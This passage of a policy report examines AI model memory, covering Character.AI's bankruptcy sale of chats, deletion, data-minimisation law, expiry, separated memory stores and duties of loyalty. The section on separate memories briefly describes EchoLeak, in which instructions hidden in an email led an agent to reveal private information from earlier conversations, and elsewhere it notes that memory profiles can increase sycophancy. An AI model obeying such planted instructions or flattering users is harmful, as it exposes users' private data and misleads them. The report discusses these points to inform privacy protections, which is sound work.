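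On December 2 the company announced that Smirks and Pangs had won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million, up from $10 million. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) denies that this is a sale to a data buyer. The chats would transfer so that people could keep using their accounts, and the accounts of users under 18 would be excluded. Excluding those accounts meets one of the states' main demands, though the sale would apparently still include whatever a 19-year-old wrote at 15. The sale still needs the court's approval, and the hearing is scheduled for December 7 and 8.

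US bankruptcy law may protect users less than they expect. *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026) explains that the special limits on selling personal data apply if the privacy policy in force on the filing date prohibits its transfer to outsiders. A sale that breaks such a policy requires an independent privacy ombudsman to advise the court. Character.AI argued that its policy allowed the transfer. It had updated that policy on July 1, while looking for a buyer, which meant it could shape the terms its users' protection depended on. The judge at first only encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman. By November 30 the court had ordered one, according to North Carolina's attorney general, cited in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026).

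A court-supervised sale can include better terms, as it did in the 23andMe bankruptcy. 23andMe also had an ombudsman, and in July 2025 it sold its business for $305 million to a nonprofit led by its co-founder, Anne Wojcicki. The nonprofit agreed to keep the existing privacy policies and let customers delete their genetic data. The Character.AI agreement that the states attacked contained no comparable promise, although the winning bidder has since said it is committed to high privacy standards.

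Character.AI's users could delete their accounts or export their data during the bankruptcy case, according to *An Update on Character.ai* (2026). Deleting before a sale is safer than asking a new owner to do it. But Jones (2026) points out in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* that the company also offered its models and training datasets for sale or licence. Deleting an account might not remove chats that were already in a training set.

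### What deletion does to bargaining power

Deleting personal data weakens the power that comes from knowing it. Once a provider has deleted a diagnosis, it can't use it to target advertising, and a thief who breaks in later can't threaten to reveal it. Deletion can't undo a decision that the assistant has already influenced, or recover a copy that someone else has taken.

Its effect on dependence is less welcome. In the price example, the rival's assistant is worth 15 a month more to the user with her memory than without it. Suppose the memory adds the same 15 to the incumbent's. If she can't move it, she pays 30 for an assistant worth 60, a gain of 30. If she deletes it, the incumbent's assistant is worth 45 to her and her outside option is still 10, so the price becomes

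$$p = \frac{45 + 10 - 10}{2} = 22.5$$

That is what she would pay if her memory were portable, but her gain would then be 37.5. Now it is only 22.5, because she has given up 15 of value to save 7.5 on the price. On these figures, she should erase the whole record only if the added privacy is worth more than 7.5 a month to her. Both the loss and the added privacy would shrink as the assistant learned about her again.

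She can do better by deleting selectively. If she removes the diagnosis but keeps her preferred layout for reports, she loses little unless she wants help with the condition. She can also export everything before deleting it. That would turn the memory power asymmetry in her favour, though she would have to keep her copy safe.

### How many people use these controls

There are few public statistics on deletion in AI assistants. For *"It's a Fair Game"* (2024), Zhiping Zhang and colleagues interviewed 19 chatbot users and found that they constantly traded privacy against usefulness and convenience. Many misunderstood how the systems handled their data, and the products' design made the risks harder to see. These interviews can explain why people leave a setting alone, but 19 people are too few to estimate how many do.

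Evidence from other services suggests that few people look for a privacy control unprompted. Johnson, Shriver and Du (2020), in *Consumer Privacy Choice in Online Advertising*, found that only 0.23% of ad impressions came from Americans who had used an industry programme to opt out of ads based on their behaviour. But in 2021, when Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking users, most American users refused. The apps asked them at the right moment, and refusing took almost no effort.

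Alarm also leads people to delete their data. In the months after 23andMe filed for bankruptcy, about 1.9 million customers, some 15% of the total, asked the company to delete theirs. Most had presumably already read their ancestry results, so they lost little by deleting the data behind them. People who use an assistant's memory every day would lose much more, so probably fewer than 15% would erase it after similar news. A prompt that let users remove only their health information, and showed them what help they would lose, would be a fairer test of what they want than a delete-everything button.

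## Limits on what is collected, kept and combined

Few people look for a way to delete their data, and those who find one can miss copies. A provider could make deletion less necessary by holding less data about them. Data minimisation is the principle of collecting and keeping only the personal data needed for a stated purpose. European law requires it, but it is hard to apply to a product that people use for almost everything.

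### What an assistant needs to know

Article 5 of the GDPR requires personal data to be adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary for a purpose the company has specified. The company must also delete or anonymise data it no longer needs. A company that breaks these rules risks a fine as large as the one Replika's owner faced. Article 25 requires companies to design their products to minimise data use. By default, a product may process only the data necessary for each specific purpose, which limits how much it collects, how long it keeps the data and who can see it.

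The rules work well when the purpose is narrow. A parcel company needs a customer's address but not her religion. An assistant's purpose may be to help with whatever she asks, and almost any fact could be useful for that one day. Let $N(t)$ be the data that a task $t$ needs. A provider that defines its purpose as every task she might bring can argue for keeping

$$N(t_1) \cup N(t_2) \cup N(t_3) \cup \dots$$

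which grows with each new use people find for the product. If the purpose is only the task in hand, the provider may keep $N(t)$ until the task is done. But then the assistant can have no persistent memory.

Britain's data protection regulator rejects the first reading. The ICO's *Data protection and privacy risks*, part of a January 2026 report on AI agents, warns against defining purposes so broadly that they cover everything. Organisations should not give an agent information "just because it might be useful in the future". The report doesn't settle how much information an agent should get, and the people the regulator consulted disagreed. Some wanted users to choose at the start what an agent may see and to widen its access as it proved reliable. Others preferred broad access from the start, because context makes an agent more useful. Slaughter and May's *ICO publishes report on agentic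 AI and its data privacy implications* notes that the report is not formal guidance. The ICO report also doesn't cover effects on competition, so it doesn't consider whether a large record makes users easier to overcharge.

Spain's regulator has given more practical advice. AEPD's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026) recommends keeping only the minimum data an agent needs, judged separately for each step of a task. An email agent checking a reply's grammar, for example, needs the text but not the recipient's name. When it sends the reply, it needs the name but has no reason to analyse the text. According to Freshfields' *Autonomous AI agents and the GDPR*, no other European regulator had published guidance on agents in comparable depth. However, the guidance is for organisations, such as an insurer setting up a claims agent. It leaves out domestic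 use, so it offers little on the assistant someone confides in at home. The GDPR still binds that assistant's provider.

### American rules

The United States has no general federal law on data minimisation. Maryland's privacy law, in force since October 2025, comes close to the European rule. It allows companies to collect only what is reasonably necessary and proportionate to provide a product the consumer has requested, and sensitive data only if strictly necessary. An assistant that offers to help with everything raises the same difficulty under Maryland's law as under the European rule.

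The FTC has so far mostly asked questions about chatbot memory. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies to explain, among other things, how they use or share personal information from chatbot conversations. PPC Land's *FTC orders seven AI chatbot companies to detail child safety measures* reports that the orders also cover summaries, inferences, retention and deletion tools. The orders don't limit what companies keep, but Bitdefender's *FTC Demands Answers from AI ‘Companion’ Makers on Kids’ Safety* reports that the agency's revised children's privacy rule tightens retention limits for users under 13.

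State legislators introduced nearly 100 chatbot bills in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, found that twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots by September. Those in New York, California and Hawaii were in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. The laws' common themes are telling users that they are talking to an AI, protecting minors, responding to crises, and stopping bots from posing as licensed professionals, but not memory. New York's first law, from 2025, mentions memory only as one of the traits that define an AI companion, as the Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* explains.

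New York's second law limits memory directly. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on October 28, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. The law (New York State Senate, *S. 9051--B*, 2026) covers users under 18. If a minor tells a chatbot about health, wellbeing or personal matters, the chatbot may not use that information after twelve hours or in a later session. The definition of a chatbot is wide enough to include general-purpose assistants. Operators must check a user's age before offering the restricted features, so an adult who doesn't prove her age gets the version for minors. Penalties run up to $25,000 per violation, and the attorney general can ask a court to order the destruction of unlawfully obtained data.

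California has also enacted new rules for companion chatbots available to children. They include limits on data and advertising, and default settings that only a parent can change, according to Ashurst Perkins Coie's *Chatbot rules continue to evolve in California and Colorado*.

### Memory that starts switched off

If memory is off by default, the assistant treats each conversation as new until the user turns memory on. Article 25 arguably supports this default, since a provider can give someone a recipe without building a profile of her. The AEPD recommends letting organisations or users disable persistent memory, if necessary for just one risky step. It adds that telling an agent to ignore its memory is not the same as turning the memory off. New America proposes "memory-free" modes for health care, law and government services.

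This design weakens all three channels for someone who leaves memory off. She has little to lose by leaving, and the assistant has less history with which to estimate her limits or influence her decisions. But the provider may still store her chats, and simulations by Kaneko and colleagues showed that even notes an assistant never consults can reveal a great deal.

Evidence from search engines and ad tracking suggests that many people would keep whichever memory setting was the default. Misunderstanding could make them even less likely to change it. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, interviewed 18 Chinese users aged 19 to 27, mainly about ChatGPT. Some thought memory lasted for only one chat, and one was unsure whether the feature existed. Such users are unlikely to turn off a memory feature they don't know about,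 or to turn on one that would help them. Asking them at the right moment, such as whether to remember an allergy they have just mentioned, would serve them better than having memory either on or off by default.

### Expiry dates

An expiry date removes information after a set time unless the user renews it. *When your AI knows you better than anyone*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site that does not represent the OECD's official view, suggests deleting conversation histories after three months. New America proposes default limits that users could extend for sensitive categories such as health and finance.

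What expiry removes depends on how often people repeat themselves. If a user mentions a fact at random times, on average $\lambda$ times a month, a store that keeps everything for $L$ months contains that fact at any given moment with probability

$$1-e^{-\lambda L}$$

With a three-month limit, an assistant's memory store has a 95% chance of containing a hobby that a user mentions monthly, but only a 12% chance of containing something she mentions once every two years. Expiry therefore mainly removes secrets she shared only once, which may be the most damaging if stolen, and leaves her habits and tastes. This reduces the assistant's knowledge of her more than its influence over her. Expiry also limits her dependence on the assistant, because she never has more than three months of stored history to lose by switching, but it does this partly by making the assistant less useful. It can also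 delete important facts that people may mention only once, such as a drug allergy.

Summaries can preserve information past its expiry date. Dorri and Zwick suggest compressing old interactions into abstract summaries while the details fade. But a line about someone's lasting fears may be more useful for steering that person than the chats it came from. Jain and colleagues found that a short profile could also increase sycophancy far more than full conversations did. An assistant can also prevent a fact from expiring by mentioning it, since the user may then repeat it and reset the expiry date. A real expiry date would have to apply to every summary of the information, and replies prompted by the assistant should not count as renewal.

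No experiment has yet compared long and short retention in an assistant that people use every day, so the cost of expiry is unknown.

### Separate memories for health, work and family

AEPD describes designs ranging from a single store, from which the agent can retrieve any item, to memory that the organisation divides by purpose, case and user. A personal assistant could divide its memory the same way, so that it never opens a user's health notes when she asks for help with a job application. New America would also attach a purpose to each item and check that purpose whenever software reads the item.

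Keeping personal data in separate stores mainly weakens an assistant's influence over the user. An assistant selling insurance can't bring up a user's illness if it can't see her health notes. Separation also limits what an intruder gets from any one store. New America describes an attack called EchoLeak, in which instructions hidden in an email made an agent reveal private information from earlier conversations. The agent had treated the new message and its old memories as one context.

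Indirect evidence suggests that separation would also help with ordinary mistakes. In PersistBench, models often let memories from one part of a user's life intrude on another, which a model can't do with memories it never receives. But separation does little for a user who wants to leave, and a provider that holds all the stores can usually still combine them.

Some facts also matter in several parts of a person's life, as epilepsy does for night shifts, diving holidays and doctors' appointments. Software would have to sort each fact, and when Dash and colleagues used a model to label sensitive memories, its labels often differed from people's judgments. Even a store of work memories with no medical notes could reveal an illness through repeated requests for time off on clinic days. The user should at least be able to mark a fact, such as an allergy, as available everywhere.

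### On the user's device or in sealed hardware

If both the model and the memory store are on the user's phone, the provider need not receive her conversations, which greatly reduces what it knows. A thief also has to attack phones one by one, although someone who seizes a phone can still recover deleted chats, as the Georgia Tech researchers showed. A company can still influence the user by designing a local assistant to flatter her or favour a product, without learning anything about her. She becomes less dependent on the provider only if she can move the memory file to a rival's software. The main drawback is lower quality, since a phone can run only a fairly small model.

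Sealed hardware allows larger models. A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that shields data from the machine's operator and can prove to the user's device which software it is running. New America recommends enclaves because end-to-end encryption protects a message only until an agent has to read it. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, has the same goal but runs on servers Apple designed. Apple promises to keep nothing after answering a request and lets outside researchers inspect the software.

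The company that runs such a server, or its data-centre supplier, still has physical possession of it. In October 2025 researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue and a security company published TEE.fail, an attack that extracted secret keys from protected areas of Intel and AMD server chips. The attack required physical access and less than $1,000 of equipment. Sealed hardware therefore protects better against remote thieves and curious employees than against an operator determined to read the data.

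### Limits on use

A rule can also allow storage of the record but restrict how people and software use it. New York's twelve-hour rule does this. Brinsa (2026) points out in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* that the law restricts use but does not ban storing every conversation.

The rule mainly weakens influence. It also slightly reduces dependence, because a teenager loses less by changing assistants if the old one is not allowed to use what she confided anyway. A thief, a court or a later owner would still find the same record.

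The law could have serious drawbacks. Brinsa reports an example from the Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank, in which a child tells a chatbot about a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a sweet that contains peanuts. The law may bar the chatbot from using what the child said earlier to give a warning. The law doesn't define a session, and even one unexpected reply may count as a violation. Tech:NYC, an industry group whose members include Google and Meta, says companies may have to restrict tutoring and homework tools. The group has an obvious interest, but the peanut example suggests at least some of the concern is justified.

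Outsiders also find it hard to verify limits on how data is used, since they rarely see what the software reads before each reply. Limits on use by courts would be easier to check. *When your AI knows you better than anyone* suggests giving AI chats a legal privilege like the one that protects conversations with a lawyer. That would weaken outsiders' power without making the assistant less helpful, but it could also keep evidence of crimes from investigators.

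### Six principles for restoring the balance

Dorri and Zwick combine several of these ideas in six design principles and link each one to the dimensions of memory it would change, such as persistence. The last column instead shows the channel of bargaining power that each principle would probably weaken most.

| Principle | Examples | Main channel |
|---|---|---|
| Align memory with the user's goals | Asking whether to remember an episode; grouping memories by her projects, such as a house move | Influence |
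| Make memory transparent and contestable | Showing what the assistant remembers and why it raised it; letting her correct or delete it | Influence |
| Build in forgetting | Expiry dates, less weight for old episodes, easy resets, fresh consent before risky uses of old data | Knowledge |
| Support human memory instead of replacing it | Helping her reconstruct and rethink a past decision | Dependence |
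| Keep memories in their own context | Separate stores, and explicit consent before reuse elsewhere | Knowledge and influence |
| Oversee the whole industry | Limits on retention, portability and erasure rights, surprise audits, public reporting | All three |

The fourth principle addresses the loss of a user's own abilities, which the other design proposals mostly miss. A user may depend on an assistant because she has stopped keeping track of her own commitments, and moving a file won't restore her ability to do so. An assistant gives her practice in judging for herself when it shows her the prices and reasons behind an old decision, but not when it just says "you always choose this".

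Each principle comes with a prediction for others to test, and several predictions concern how people feel. For example, Dorri and Zwick expect transparency to increase trust even when the asymmetry stays high. If they are right, a company could reassure its users with an attractive memory page while keeping all its power over them. Tests of these designs should therefore also measure what users pay, what an outsider could infer about them and how easily they can leave.

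### Duties of loyalty

A duty of loyalty would be a much broader limit on use. The provider could use what it knows about a user only in her interest, much as a lawyer must with a client. Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, argued in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016) that some online companies resemble doctors and lawyers because people depend on them, entrust them with sensitive information and can't easily check what they do with it. Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog, in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021), would forbid companies to process data or design products in ways that conflict with the best interests of the people who trust them. The Data Care Act, first introduced in the US Senate in 2018, would create a duty of this kind.

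In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), Lina Khan and David Pozen objected that a company's directors already owe loyalty to its shareholders, whose interests conflict with those of users if the company makes its money from targeted advertising. They also feared that a vague duty would distract lawmakers from stronger measures against dominant companies. Balkin replied in *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* (2020) that directors must obey the law even when this costs shareholders money, so a statute could put users first. That answers the legal objection, but the company would still have a financial reason to test how much disloyalty would go unpunished.

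The comparison with a lawyer fits assistants better than social networks, because people ask assistants for advice. But the law would have to specify who decides what is in a user's interest. An assistant that withholds a user's resignation letter for her own good could claim to be loyal. A workable duty of loyalty would require the assistant to follow her permissible instructions and allow it to object openly.

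A duty of loyalty would address influence and personal pricing because both involve using knowledge of the user against her. A loyal provider couldn't steer a well-off traveller to a more expensive seat in return for payment from an airline, or raise her fare because she had to get to a funeral. But dependence can cost a user money even if the provider never uses its knowledge against her. The user in the price example pays more simply because she would have to start again with another provider. New America therefore calls for duties of care and loyalty backed by portable memory. Lawmakers could borrow the rule that a client can usually take her file to another lawyer, but this would amount to a portability right.

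### What less memory costs the user

The main objection to all these limits is that assistants often help less when they know less. In the experiment by Kaneko and colleagues, assistants gave clearly better replies when they consulted their notes. One person interviewed by Zhang and colleagues valued not having to re-enter everything during a long assignment, and another liked the idea of an assistant that remembered what they had confided.

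The loss would probably be greatest for people who find it hard to repeat themselves, such as someone with a brain injury, a painful hand condition or a long medical history. But Dorri and Zwick expect memory power asymmetry to do most harm to people who are ill, short of money or unsure of their own memory. The people who benefit most from an assistant's memory may therefore also be most at risk from it. Dorri and Zwick predict that well-being rises with some memory, then falls once an assistant keeps years of history across every part of life. Nobody has tested that prediction or found the point at which well-being starts to fall.

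Of the fixes that Kaneko and colleagues tested, a simple instruction to the assistant harmed its replies far less than anonymising what users typed. On this evidence, stopping an assistant from prying does very little harm to its replies, while protecting users from anyone who obtains its notes does more.

A short list of exceptions could reduce the drawbacks of stricter limits. The user would write down facts that would be dangerous to lose, such as allergies, medicines and people who must never learn her address. The list would not expire, and she could read all of it. For adults, this would prevent the loss of facts like a peanut allergy, with little loss of privacy. New York's law appears not to allow such a list for children.

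### When one remedy undermines another

Portability works best when there is a full history to move, but minimisation aims to keep as little data as possible. If chats expire after three months, a user who leaves after five years can export only the last three months. If a full history is moved, the new provider may receive much more than it needs. The European guidelines of 2017 make the new provider responsible for not keeping the excess. A provider could instead offer users a copy before each deletion, so that users hold any long archive themselves.

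A limit on memory can require collecting new data. New York's law makes companies check ages to decide whose personal information a chatbot may use. To contain this problem, it requires them to delete the information collected for the check immediately, with narrow legal exceptions. They must also offer a method that does not use government identification or that keeps the user anonymous to them.

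Limits on keeping and reading records are harder to reconcile with safety. A company may need weeks of records to notice that someone is becoming suicidal, or that many innocent-looking questions add up to preparation for an attack. New York's twelve-hour rule has no exception for a child who mentioned self-harm the day before, although the state's 2025 law still requires AI companions to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts. Investigators also need records after something goes wrong, and a provider that can't read conversations in sealed hardware can't easily supply them.

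AEPD recognises that logs can protect people or subject them to excessive surveillance. It suggests that components shared between several tasks, such as the language model, record only where a request came from and what type it was. The organisation can keep the content of requests in a separate log for each purpose. A consumer assistant could similarly have a safety log that neither the assistant nor the advertising system could read, with its own short retention period. A court could still order the company to hand over that log.
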